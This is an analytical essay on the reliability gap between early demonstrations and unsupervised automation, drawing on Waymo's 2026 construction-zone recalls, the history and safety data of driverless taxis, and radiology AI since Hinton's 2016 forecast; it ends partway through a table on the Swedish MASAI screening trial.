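Road works are common but change from day to day. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April, in which Waymo cars drove past signs closing a ramp and entered construction zones on the freeway. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had better ways to track closures. Then, on 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes where construction was under way. In some circumstances the software failed to recognise the construction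 zone, or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

Highway authorities had planned the Phoenix closures, so Waymo could have known where they would be. The May events were foreseeable in a more general sense, because the April ones had shown that the cars could miss a closure. But the first set of changes dealt with information about closures and how staff responded to them, while the Bay Area failures also involved how the software weighed one danger against another. Fixing one cause of failure can easily leave another in place.

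The dates also show shared causes, with five cars making the mistake on one day and seven on another. Cars running the same release tend to interpret the same cones in much the same way, whereas human drivers might have differed.

After the May events, Waymo again restricted its *operating domain* (the places, conditions and types of case in which a system may work) by limiting freeway driving. In June it recalled 3,871 cars, its second recall in just over a month (Insurance Journal, *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones*, 2026). The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them more priority over other hazards and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car in a zone. Restricting the operating domain let Waymo keep most of its service running while it worked on the fault, and it began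 to return to the freeways on 25 June.

### Whether general reasoning shortens the tail

The model's most pessimistic assumption is that the system learns nothing about a new kind of case from the kinds it already knows. But people can: a new employee who has never seen a refund request from an executor can still work out what to do with one. If AI systems can reason this way, they won't need an example of every rare situation, and the later nines may come much faster than Hutter's formula implies.

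Patel put a version of this argument to Karpathy, saying that a model with some common sense will understand what to do when someone at the roadside waves a car down, even without training on that gesture. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) makes a similar case for models that combine vision and language, citing a police officer directing traffic by hand after a collision. The company also reports that replacing many specialised modules with a few large models lets it benefit from the same scaling as language models.

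General reasoning might help in two ways, with very different consequences for a forecast. It could let a system learn more from each example. If one example taught the system as much as a hundred used to, then with a = 1 its error rate would be ten times lower at every stage, which is one extra nine. But this is a one-time gain, because the next nine would still take a hundred times more data. The later nines would come faster only if reasoning also let the system generalise more and more widely as it learned. Hutter thinks it plausible that the way a real system groups similar cases depends on how much data it has, which would change the exponent, but he leaves open by how much.

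There is good evidence for the head start. A system that only recalled what it had seen before couldn't have solved open problems in physics, as Anthropic says its latest model did, and could hardly have matched professionals on 41.3% of varied freelance projects. But these results concern how often a system succeeds at new tasks, at success rates far below 99%, so they don't show how fast the remaining errors disappear.

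The evidence on small changes to familiar tasks is less encouraging. Rabanser and colleagues found that rewording an instruction could still make recent models fail. Understanding a rewording, such as "Friday AM" for "Friday morning", takes much less reasoning than handling a dead customer's refund. In October 2025, Karpathy told Patel that agents aren't good at departing from patterns found on the internet. That was his impression, and models have improved a great deal since.

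Waymo's record is hard to interpret. Its post doesn't give error rates with and without the more general models, so it doesn't test the claim. The incidents count only partly against the argument. In the September school-bus cases and the power cut, the cars already had a suitable response, but a conflicting feature caused the trouble in the first and a queue caused it in the second. The construction zones are a better test, because common sense should be enough to understand cones and closure signs, and the cars sometimes failed to. But a car has to react within a fraction of a second, and Waymo's cars run smaller models trained using large ones, so these failures don't show what the largest models could do with more time.

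Developers can also try to produce the rare cases artificially. Waymo says its cars cover millions of miles a week on the road and tens of billions in simulation. If the simulated driving is 10,000 times the road driving, and a simulated mile is as useful as a real one, simulation would add two nines of reliability under the model with a = 1. The real benefit is probably smaller, because a simulation can leave out situations nobody has thought of.

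Reasoning should help most with rare situations and odd combinations. It helps less when the world has changed in a way the system can't observe, since a refund system can't apply a policy it hasn't been given, however well it reasons. Reasoning may also make shared failures worse. If thousands of shops ran their refund systems on the same general model, a fraudster who found one misleading wording could quickly use it against all of them.

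## Self-driving cars from the first demonstrations to driverless service

In October 2010, Google revealed that its experimental cars had covered 1,000 miles of public roads in California without a person taking over. Ten years later, the public could hail a car with nobody at the wheel for the first time, in one metropolitan area, and the service didn't reach ten cities until 2026. Driving is the best-documented case of a gap between an early gain and unsupervised automation, because many people put dates on their predictions and US regulators make companies report their crashes.

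### Three races and a thousand miles

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, held a race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert in March 2004. The course was 142 miles long, and the best vehicle traveled 7.4 miles. Nineteen months later, five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course. In November 2007, six finished a 60-mile course through a mock town, where they had to obey traffic rules and cope with other moving vehicles.

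Google started its self-driving project in 2009 with several leading engineers from the races. The company's founders set the team ten routes of 100 miles each, which the cars had to drive without help from the person behind the wheel. By autumn 2010 the cars had completed all ten. They had driven about 140,000 miles in total, with people occasionally taking over.

Finishing 1,000 miles is a weak test of safety. According to Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, human drivers on comparable streets have an injury crash about once every 265,000 miles. An unsupervised car that hurt somebody every 10,000 miles, about 27 times as often, would still have a 90% chance of finishing 1,000 miles without hurting anyone. Google's team could also repeat a route until the car got through it, so the cars may not have been able to drive that far on a typical day.

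One failure in 1,000 miles is three nines of reliability per mile, and human drivers' rate of injury crashes corresponds to 5.4 nines. At the pace Karpathy recalled from Tesla, gaining the remaining 2.4 nines would have taken four to six years, and Google's cars would have matched human drivers between 2014 and 2016. The calculation is rough because a person having to take over isn't the same as an injury crash, but it shows how an informed person in 2010 could have expected driverless cars within a few years.

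### Predictions with dates

Several of the people running these projects did expect that, or said they did:

| Who | When | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google co-founder | September 2012 | Ordinary people will experience self-driving cars within five years | Supervised rides for selected people in 2017, driverless public rides in 2020 |
| Chris Urmson, head of Google's project | March 2015 | His son won't need a driving licence in four and a half years | No driverless public service by then |
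| Mark Fields, head of Ford | August 2016 | Ford will have a fully autonomous ride-hailing vehicle in service in 2021 | Ford closed its self-driving venture in 2022 |
| John Zimmer, Lyft co-founder | September 2016 | Most Lyft rides will be in autonomous cars within five years | Almost none were |
| Elon Musk, head of Tesla | April 2019 | Over a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla's first service began in 2025, with staff in the cars |

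Urmson was stating his team's aim more than making a forecast. Brin's forecast came true on time if we count supervised rides, with a safety driver in the car, but three years late if we count only driverless ones.

Waymo's own plans were just as ambitious. On 31 May 2018, Fiat Chrysler announced that Waymo would buy up to 62,000 of its minivans for a driverless fleet. Lee (2025), in *What if AI timelines are too aggressive?*, recalls that the news excited him and that he had believed since 2017 that large-scale commercialisation was close. Waymo had 3,871 cars when it recalled them in June 2026, about 6% of the planned maximum.

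Waymo started charging for rides around Phoenix in December 2018, but generally with a safety driver aboard. The company earned little at this stage because it still had to pay drivers. It opened a driverless service to the public there in October 2020.

These predictions are a biased sample, since company heads have investors and recruits to impress. Christiano, whose bets on driverless taxis are discussed below, wrote that most people he spoke to in technology and academia in 2016 were sceptical. Three of them worked on self-driving cars and thought it was crazy to give even odds of a ten-city service by 2023. Polling engineers privately would have produced a better forecast than reading the announcements.

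### The Uber and Cruise crashes

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The car's safety driver was looking at her phone. Federal investigators found that the software had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her, and that Uber hadn't designed it to allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk, even though people do so every day. The crash also showed that a safety driver gives little protection when not paying attention. Uber gave up developing its own robotaxis in 2020.

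By 2023, General Motors' Cruise was Waymo's main rival in San Francisco. On 2 October that year, a human driver there hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, as it would after a minor collision, and dragged her about 20 feet. This combination of events was rare, but Cruise's behaviour afterwards also damaged the company. California's vehicle regulator suspended its permits and accused it of misrepresenting the safety of its cars. Cruise stopped driverless operation everywhere that month, and General Motors ended the robotaxi programme in December 2024.

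Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, counted 38 driverless Cruise crashes in 2023 that were, or may have been, serious enough to report to the police, and 16 for Waymo. Cruise's higher count could mean that its cars drove more. A crash rate might show whether they were less reliable than Waymo's, but nobody outside the company can calculate one because Cruise didn't publish comparable mileage.

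### Christiano's bets

Early in 2016, Paul Christiano bet at even odds that self-driving ride-hailing would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. Nearly everyone he talked to disagreed, so he made about a dozen similar bets. He put the probability at 60% in April 2016, between 50% and 60% in mid-2017, and below 50% by 2018. He lost because only Phoenix clearly counted at the deadline. San Francisco was close, but the other candidates were small trials or had waiting lists.

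Looking back, he thought that the evidence available in 2016 justified a probability of 30% to 40%. He had spent only 10 to 20 hours on the subject, and the experts' doubts reflected obstacles that they found hard to put into words. But he also argued that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%, because by 2023 the technology and the law were mature enough that the date depended on chance events such as the pandemic. A single outcome can't show which forecast was most reasonable. A common scoring rule squares the gap between forecast and outcome, giving penalties of 0.36 for a forecast of 60%, 0.12 for 35% and 0.01 for 10%. The most extreme forecast on the correct side always scores best, so forecasters can be judged only over many questions.

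In the discussion under his post, Christiano gave a new median forecast of two and a half years, or about the end of January 2026, for when a member of the public could hail a self-driving car in ten of the fifty largest US cities. Some of his bets had also required the service to cover more than half of a city's commutes. His median for that version was three and a half years, or early 2027.

The service reached ten cities close to when he expected, roughly two to six months after his median and between two and a half and three years after the deadline he lost on. A Verge article on the safety data Waymo released in March 2026, reproduced on thevergetoday.pages.dev, puts the company in ten cities with about 3,000 vehicles. TechSpot counted eleven in late July. Only Orlando is outside the fifty largest cities, so the other ten met his wording by then at the latest. Counting San Jose separately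 moves the date back to about March, since KALW's *Waymo expands service in South Bay* (2026) confirms that the Bay Area service covers parts of it.

When a city counts as having public service is open to some argument. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a release from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), dates public service in San Francisco to 2022. The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* dates it to June 2024, when Waymo dropped its waiting list. Requiring open access in every city would therefore give a later date than March.

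Several cities may still not meet the version of the bet that covers half of all commutes. Waymo's Los Angeles service area, for example, is 210 square miles, while the city alone covers about 470. Because commutes cluster in busier districts, the service area could include a much larger share of commutes than of land, but both ends of a trip must be inside it.

### From one city to fifteen

Once Waymo's first driverless service was running, growth was slow and then fast. Teoh and colleagues give its driverless mileage in Phoenix as 74,000 in 2020, about what five or six ordinary American cars cover in a year, and 20.9 million in 2024. Weekly paid rides across all cities grew like this:

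| Date | Paid rides a week |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | 10,000 |
| May 2024 | 50,000 |
| April 2025 | 250,000 |
| Early 2026 | over 500,000 |

eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* pointed out that rides had grown 25-fold in the two years to April 2025, and suggested that Waymo would probably reach a million a week by early 2026 if that rate continued. UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, which relays a TechCrunch report, gives the actual figure as a little over half that. Growth had slowed from fivefold a year to about twofold, and a forecaster who extended the trend for even one year was out by a factor of two.

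Waymo now opens service in new cities much faster than it did in its first. It began testing around Phoenix with nobody in the driver's seat in late 2017 and took three years to open that service to the public. *Waymo will soon go fully autonomous in four more cities* (Holt, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the company was about to remove the human supervisors in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported that by 2 September it was gradually admitting the public in three of them. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026) counted 15 cities on 3 November.

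Driverless service is still a tiny part of American driving. Waymo covered about 50 million driverless miles between April and June 2026. At that rate, it drives roughly one of every 16,000 miles Americans travel by road.

### Whether the cars are safer than human drivers

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports that they had 82% fewer crashes with any injury, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death, than average human drivers would have had over the same distance on the same kinds of street. The cars were in about 183 injury crashes, compared with about 1,024 expected for human drivers, and in about three serious ones, compared with about 58. The 95% figure is less certain because it rests on so few crashes, but even if the cars' true average over that distance were as high as nine, it would still be about 85% below the human figure.

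The comparison needs several adjustments, and Waymo chose them. About a third of people's injury crashes go unreported to the police, so the company raises the human injury rate to compensate. It also weights the human rate towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which tend to be busier and more dangerous.

Teoh and colleagues at the insurers' institute used a different method. They took the crash reports that companies had to file with the federal regulator from July 2021 to December 2024 and removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They then excluded those that happened off public roads, involved a human driving, or weren't really crashes, such as a parking gate hitting the car. For each of the remaining 736 with a usable description, they judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They decided that a reasonable person would or might have done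 so in only 22% of them. Of those, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, in about 50 million miles of driving.

This works out at 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas, which is 68% lower (with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%). The two methods produce very different injury rates but nearly the same ratio between the cars and people:

| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's comparison | IIHS study |
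|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 3.77 | 1.49 |
| Waymo's driverless cars | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Reduction | 82% | 81% |

Waymo counts every alleged injury and adjusts the human rate upwards, whereas the institute leaves out trivial incidents and doesn't adjust the human rate. Even when Waymo's higher count for its own cars is compared with the institute's lower human rate, the cars' rate is 55% lower. This comparison mixes different years and cities, but it suggests that the choice of method can't explain the whole advantage.

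The institute did find that Waymo's rate was higher than the human rate in one city, Austin, by 4% according to the press release and 3% according to the paper. This result depends on two crashes in a little over half a million miles. With one crash the rate would have been about 48% lower than the human rate, and with three about 55% higher, so the figure is almost no evidence of how Waymo compares with human drivers there. Waymo's own data now include 21 million miles in Austin, with 84% fewer injury crashes.

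In San Francisco, the institute found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes, although injury crashes were about 76% lower. Waymo puts the reduction in injury crashes at 90%. The difference is probably mainly due to the crash rate used for human drivers, which is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in Waymo's comparison and 1.27 in the institute's. The institute used the whole urban area, including suburbs, while Waymo weighted its figure towards the dense streets where its riders go. Waymo's approach seems fairer in principle, but it makes the result depend on a model of how crash risk varies by location.

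Much of the remaining crash risk comes from other people's driving. In the institute's data, Waymo's cars rear-ended another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. Rear-end collisions make up nearly half of the injury crashes in Waymo's count. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, which examined 78 of the more serious crashes, describes an SUV that tried to get around a Waymo on a freeway and hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Waymo's comparison leaves out a crash like that if nothing touches the Waymo, as police statistics would for a human driver in the same position.

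Some of the advantage comes from empty cars. Nearly half of the Waymos in the institute's 64 crashes had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to injure. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues defend comparing the cars with how people really drive, but add that crashing less often than people do doesn't by itself make a service safe.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon who has long studied the safety of self-driving cars, has two main objections. The first is that there is too little data on deaths. He told The New Republic that Waymo would have to drive a billion miles before anyone could tell how its fatality rate compares with that of human drivers. The institute's figures support him. Human drivers in its comparison were in about 22 fatal crashes per billion miles, which is 1.1 over the 50 million miles Waymo had driven.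 The institute found no fatal crashes over that distance, but a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of the same result. Even over 271 million miles, such a fleet would be expected to have only about six fatal crashes.

His other objection is that most of the driving so far has been in fairly easy conditions, without snowstorms or hurricanes. Waymo's 271.3 million miles come entirely from Phoenix, the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, so the record doesn't yet cover the other ten cities. The cars will face snow in Denver this winter. Waymo has a newer vehicle that the Los Angeles Times describes as better equipped for extreme weather, but no one can tell from results in Phoenix how well it will cope.

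Crash counts also leave out other kinds of harm. In March 2026 a Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, and such incidents rarely appear in the data that companies must report. Most of the failures at stopped school buses, dark junctions and construction zones are also missing from that data.

Commentators disagree about whether this evidence shows that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. Zipper (2026), in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, argued that we still don't know. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replied that an 80% to 90% reduction in serious crashes is far too large to leave the question open. The Argument has the better case on injuries, since an outside group using a different method got nearly the same result as the company. Zipper's caution is still reasonable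 for deaths, and for cities and weather that are new to the cars.

### Tesla and the Chinese companies

All of these figures are for Waymo. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) explains that companies must report crashes but not mileage, and that Waymo's competitors don't volunteer their mileage, so researchers can't compare the companies.

Tesla began its Austin service in 2025 with staff in the cars. In late July 2026, Electrek put Tesla's total at 380,000 unsupervised miles, about 0.14% of Waymo's. By Waymo's estimate, human drivers would have had one or two injury crashes over that distance, so even a complete record of Tesla's crashes couldn't yet show whether its cars were safer than human drivers. Tesla may still expand quickly, since it already makes cars in large numbers, but its driverless mileage is roughly what Waymo's was around 2021.

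China's three largest operators, Baidu, WeRide and Pony.ai, had about 3,000 robotaxis between them in 2026, according to an estimate that the analyst Lei Xing gave The New Republic. Waymo's fleet is about the same size. City governments in Beijing and Shanghai have helped by creating pilot zones and licensing systems, and Pony.ai reported covering its costs across Guangzhou two weeks after introducing a new vehicle there. Fleet size is weak evidence of reliability because it doesn't measure how often the cars crash or need help, but it does show that driverless service isn't limited to a single company with unusually patient owners.

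### What caused the delay

Reliability, cost, regulation, the pandemic and funding all delayed driverless service, but no study has measured how much each contributed. Comparing places and periods in which one of these obstacles was absent narrows the range of plausible answers.

Regulation was probably not the main obstacle before 2023. Nine of the first eleven cities with driverless service are in Arizona, Texas, Georgia, Florida and Tennessee, all of which allowed driverless cars by 2019. Companies could have opened there years earlier if their cars had been ready and cheap enough. Regulation had more effect in California, where in 2023 the state delayed a vote on paid driverless rides in San Francisco. It matters more now that the cars work. New York's governor has withdrawn a proposal to allow driverless taxis outside New York City, and the city let Waymo's testing permit expire.

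The pandemic had a limited effect too. Waymo suspended its rides in March 2020 and opened the driverless service that October, so the interruption can account for only a few months of the ten-year wait. The pandemic may have caused further delays afterwards, because demand for ride-hailing collapsed, and Christiano considered it a major setback. But even if it delayed everything by two years, the service would otherwise have reached its tenth city in about March 2024, still too late for his bets.

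Cost limited the size of the fleets more than it delayed the first driverless rides. The New Republic reports that a single lidar sensor (a laser device for measuring distance) cost more than $50,000 a decade ago and that Chinese manufacturers now sell some for as little as $200. The full set of sensors and computers on Waymo's sixth-generation vehicle costs an estimated $20,000. At the older prices, a driverless taxi would have struggled to undercut one with a human driver, however safe it was. Cheaper hardware helps explain why expansion came in 2025 and 2026. It does not explain why Google's cars still needed a safety driver in 2016, because the company could easily afford the sensors for a test fleet.

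A lack of funding mostly made the other problems worse. Uber, Ford and General Motors all left after losing large sums, and Waymo continued because Alphabet kept funding it. If the cars had been reliable in 2018, money would have been easy to find, as the plan for 62,000 minivans suggests. The withdrawals left fewer companies competing, which may have slowed the later expansion.

Reliability is therefore the best remaining explanation for most of the wait before 2020. Waymo had money, permission and willing customers in Phoenix, but it still kept safety drivers in most of its cars. After 2020 the causes are harder to separate. Waymo expanded slowly in cities where it already had permission, probably because it was fixing its software, waiting for cheaper vehicles and trying to avoid a crash like the ones that ended its rivals' programmes.

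### How long the gap was, and what it implies for other tasks

The length of the gap depends on which demonstration starts the clock:

| Starting point | To driverless public service (October 2020) | To ten cities (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA's mock town, November 2007 | 13 years | 18 years |
| Google's 1,000 miles, autumn 2010 | 10 years | 15 years |
| Karpathy's perfect ride, about 2014 | 6 to 7 years | about 12 years |

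Karpathy's ride is the most natural starting point for an outsider, because it is what a passenger would have seen. The system seemed flawless, but it took at least six more years to become usable without supervision in one city. These figures are also for the company that succeeded. Uber and Cruise carried passengers in their cars too, but neither established a lasting driverless service.

The time between the first city and the tenth is a weaker guide to the automation of office work. A robotaxi company has to buy cars, build depots, map streets and hire staff in every new place, while a shop could switch on a reliable refund system for all its customers in a day. An office system can also use a much larger model than a car can carry, and spend longer on a hard case.

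The ten years before the first driverless service are a better comparison for tasks that still need a similar gain in reliability. After their 1,000 miles, Google's cars needed about 2.4 more nines to match human drivers on injuries. The refund system, at 90% reliability, needs only two-thirds of a nine more before the shop can stop checking $50 decisions, but about 2.7 more nines when an error costs $5,000. The history of self-driving cars therefore gives no reason to expect a ten-year wait for the $50 decisions. For the $5,000 ones, it suggests that the shop may need to keep checking for more than a year or two, even after an impressive trial.

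The strength of that warning depends on whether a new task is more like Waymo's first city or its fourteenth. If Patel is right that giving current models a new task is like taking a working car to a new city, the wait could be short, since Waymo recently did that in about two months. If he is wrong, and each task has its own long tail that developers must work through from the start, the ten years Waymo took in its first city are the more relevant precedent. A forecaster can look for early signs by checking whether a system that has become reliable at one kind of refund needs months or only days to become equally reliable at the next.

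## Radiology after the forecasts of 2016

Radiologists, the doctors who read medical scans, are still in short supply in the United States ten years after the best-known forecast of automation in medicine. Software has become very good at parts of the reading, and regulators have let it work without a person in a few narrow uses. Reading scans had looked easier to automate than driving because the scans are digital files, the software can spend more than a fraction of a second on each one, and a hospital doesn't have to buy a fleet of vehicles to use it.

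### Hinton's forecast

Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that he called it "completely obvious" that AI would do the same tasks better within five years, or ten at most. The later deadline is the end of 2026. Gans, an economist who was in the room, recalls that nobody on stage objected, including two other leading AI researchers. Medical Brief's *AI changing radiology, but not replacing human input* (2025) reports that the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel said in 2017 that machine learning would soon put radiologists out of work.

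Gans separates the prediction that software would read scans better than radiologists from the advice to stop training them. Even if the prediction came true, hospitals might still need just as many radiologists, because reading might be only part of the job, insurers might insist on a doctor, or cheaper reading might lead to more scans. If the advice was wrong, following it would have left the country short of radiologists for years. An American radiologist trains for about five years after medical school. At the 2025 intake of about 1,200 a year, a five-year halt would have meant about 6,000 fewer new radiologists, and restarting the training wouldn't have helped for another five years.

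A 2017 result seemed to support the prediction. A team at Stanford trained a model called CheXNet on more than 100,000 chest X-rays, and it detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of four radiologists. But the comparison covered only one question about one kind of image, and the margin was small. On the F1 score, which combines the share of pneumonia cases found with the share of pneumonia diagnoses that are correct, CheXNet scored 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387. Both scores are low because they were measured against other radiologists' readings of the same X-rays, and the radiologists often disagreed.

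### What happened to radiologists

In *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, a 2025 article first published in Works in Progress, Mousa reports that American hospitals offered a record 1,208 radiology training positions that year, 4% more than in 2024, and that vacancy rates were at an all-time high. She puts radiologists' average income in 2025 at $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. Quiroz-Gutierrez gives $571,000 for 2025, presumably from a different survey. US consumer prices rose by about 36% over that decade, so on Mousa's figures radiologists' real income rose by about 9%.

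Some of the other evidence is weaker than it looks. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, points to a shortage of 600 imaging technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area. Technologists operate the scanners but don't interpret the scans, so the shortage is evidence of demand for scans and only indirect evidence of demand for radiologists. El Espectador's *La IA no sustituirá a los radiólogos, pero cambiará drásticamente su trabajo* says the number of radiologists should grow by 26% or more over the next three decades. Growth of 26% would be less than 1% a year, and nobody can know how AI will affect hiring in the 2040s.

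Many AI products were available for radiology. Golshani and Joseph (2026), in *Three Decades of Food and Drug Administration Authorizations*, counted 1,430 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by the end of 2025. Annual authorisations rose from fewer than two before 2015 to 331 in 2025. Radiology accounted for 1,094 of the total, according to GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026), a press release from the company of the first paper's lead author. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, gives a newer total of about 1,600 across all of medicine.

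These counts are a poor measure of how much reading the software does. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* found that a substantial share of new authorisations are for AI built into scanners. Nearly all products reach the market by a route that requires the maker to show only that they are substantially equivalent to an existing product. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 devices to registered prospective trials, and found only three that had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. About half of American radiologists use AI at all. The experts who spoke to CNN for *This job has become the ultimate case study* mentioned using it to decide which scans to read first, improve image quality and summarise reports.

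### Why good scores did not remove the reader

Mousa explains that most AI products perform one task on one type of image, such as checking a chest CT scan for lung nodules. A radiologist still has to examine the rest of the scan. About 60% of the products are for stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, but these conditions account for only a minority of the scans that American hospitals take.

A hospital can't automate the reading of scans just by running many narrow products together. Suppose it runs 50 of them on every scan, and each one raises a false alarm on 2% of healthy patients. If the false alarms are independent, 64% of healthy patients will have at least one, so somebody still has to look at most of their scans.

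Accuracy also falls when software moves to a new hospital, where the equipment and patients are different. Mousa says it can drop by up to 20 percentage points. A product whose accuracy falls from 95% to 75% makes five times as many errors. Yet among the 2024 models whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38% were tested on data from a single hospital.

Rare findings form a long tail like the one in Hutter's model. Developers often make the problem worse by leaving out of the training data images that are blurry or that experts disagree about, so the software learns mostly from easy cases. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding because staples leave bright streaks in the image.

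El Espectador reports an estimated error rate of 3% to 5% for diagnostic imaging, which puts human reliability at only about 95% to 97%, far below what driving requires. Radiology is hard to automate because a system has to reach that level on everything that might appear in a scan, at every hospital.

American radiology had already seen an early gain in the 1990s, when trials showed that software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms (breast X-rays) helped doctors find more cancers. The FDA approved the software in 1998, and by 2010 doctors were using it on about 74% of American mammograms. Mousa describes a study of 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics, seven of which adopted the software. Doctors at those seven did 20% more biopsies but found no more cancer. In 2018, Medicare, the public insurer for older people, stopped paying extra for mammograms read with the software.

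One likely cause is that doctors took the absence of a mark as a sign that nothing was wrong. This habit would undermine any supervised automation. Doctors' skills may also fade. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, cites a study of doctors who looked for bowel growths. After AI became routine, they found growths in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4% before. Because the study only compared results before and after, something else could have caused the decline.

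Liability makes it more expensive to remove the radiologist. Diagnostic errors account for roughly a third of American malpractice payouts, and a faulty program could harm many patients before anyone noticed. According to Mousa, insurers' contracts now often cover only interpretations that a licensed doctor has reviewed. A hospital that issued software's reports without that review might have to pay for the mistakes itself. In the refund formula, this would raise the loss per error and so lower the no-check threshold.

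### How much of the job is reading

A 2012 study at three hospitals found that radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest on work such as supervising scans, talking to other doctors and teaching. If software took over all the reading and nothing else changed, a hospital would need 36% fewer radiologists. It would need as many as before if the number of scans then rose by 56% and the other work rose with it.

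An increase of that size has happened before. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists could read scans faster, and patients got their results in about half the time. From 2000 to 2008, the number of scans per insured American rose by 60%. Doctors began ordering scans that had previously been too slow to be useful, such as whole-body CT scans for more ordinary injuries.

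A reader commenting on Mousa's article objected that many radiologists now work remotely and do little except read images. The 36% figure is also 14 years old. If reading takes up 80% of a radiologist's time and is automated, the number of scans has to grow fivefold to keep everyone employed. Radiologists who see patients or do procedures are therefore much safer from automation than those who read scans at home, and an average for the whole profession hides this.

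### Where software works without a reader

In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR to screen people for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the system decides whether to refer them to a specialist. Eye doctors rather than radiologists normally do this work, but it is the clearest example of a regulator letting software interpret medical images alone.

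The evidence came from a trial of 900 people with diabetes. The company had to set its targets in advance. They were to correctly identify at least 85% of the people who had the disease (the *sensitivity*) and at least 82.5% of those who didn't (the *specificity*). Sánchez reports a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%.

These figures are surprisingly low for unsupervised automation. If 240 of 1,000 patients had the disease, about the same share as in the trial, the system would miss 31 of them and wrongly refer 71 people without it, an error rate of about 10%. The refund shop couldn't accept that error rate without a check, even for $50 decisions. But a person with a false alarm only has to see an eye doctor, and a patient whose disease the system misses can be screened again the next year. Many people with diabetes don't get their eyes examined regularly, so for them the alternative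 to the system may be no examination.

The FDA also restricted when the system can be used. According to Mousa, the patient must be an adult with no earlier diagnosis of the disease, the photographs must meet a minimum resolution, and the system must reject poor images and refer the patient to a specialist. If a clinic follows these rules, the manufacturer pays for damage that the system's mistakes cause. This deals with the insurance problem, but only for a product whose maker is confident enough to accept the risk.

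The Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification in 2022 for ChestLink, which reports on chest X-rays without a radiologist when it classifies them as normal with high confidence. It defers the rest to people. Plesner and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, tested it on stored X-rays from 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals, 1,100 of whom had abnormal X-rays.

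ChestLink recognised 99.1% of the abnormal X-rays, whereas the radiologists' original reports had mentioned an abnormality in only 72.3%, although the radiologists may have left out minor problems they already knew about. But the system achieved this by leaving more than 91% of all the X-rays for a radiologist to read. It would have cleared only 130 on its own, and ten of those (7.7%) were abnormal, though only one had a critical finding. The system would save more work at a clinic where most patients are healthy.

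Some European radiologists doubt that the law allows software to work alone. Ángel Morales, who coordinates the AI committee of Spain's radiology society, told Xataka for *La IA no ha acabado con los radiólogos* that European law requires effective supervision by a radiologist and rules out autonomous clinical decisions. ChestLink's certification suggests that his claim is too broad, and supervising a system needn't mean reading every image it handles.

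### Replacing one reader out of two

European breast screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, so software can replace one of them while a person still looks at every patient's images. The MASAI trial in Sweden tested this on 105,934 women who attended screening between April 2021 and December 2022. Researchers randomly assigned half of the women to the usual two readers and half to a system that scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, about a tenth of the total. The system also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists were told to look at the images without the marks first, which may have made them less likely to rely on the marks too much.

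In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported how many cancers the screening found. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) then followed the women to count *interval cancers*, which are found after a clear result and before the next screening.

| | With AI | Two readers |
|---|---|---|
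| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
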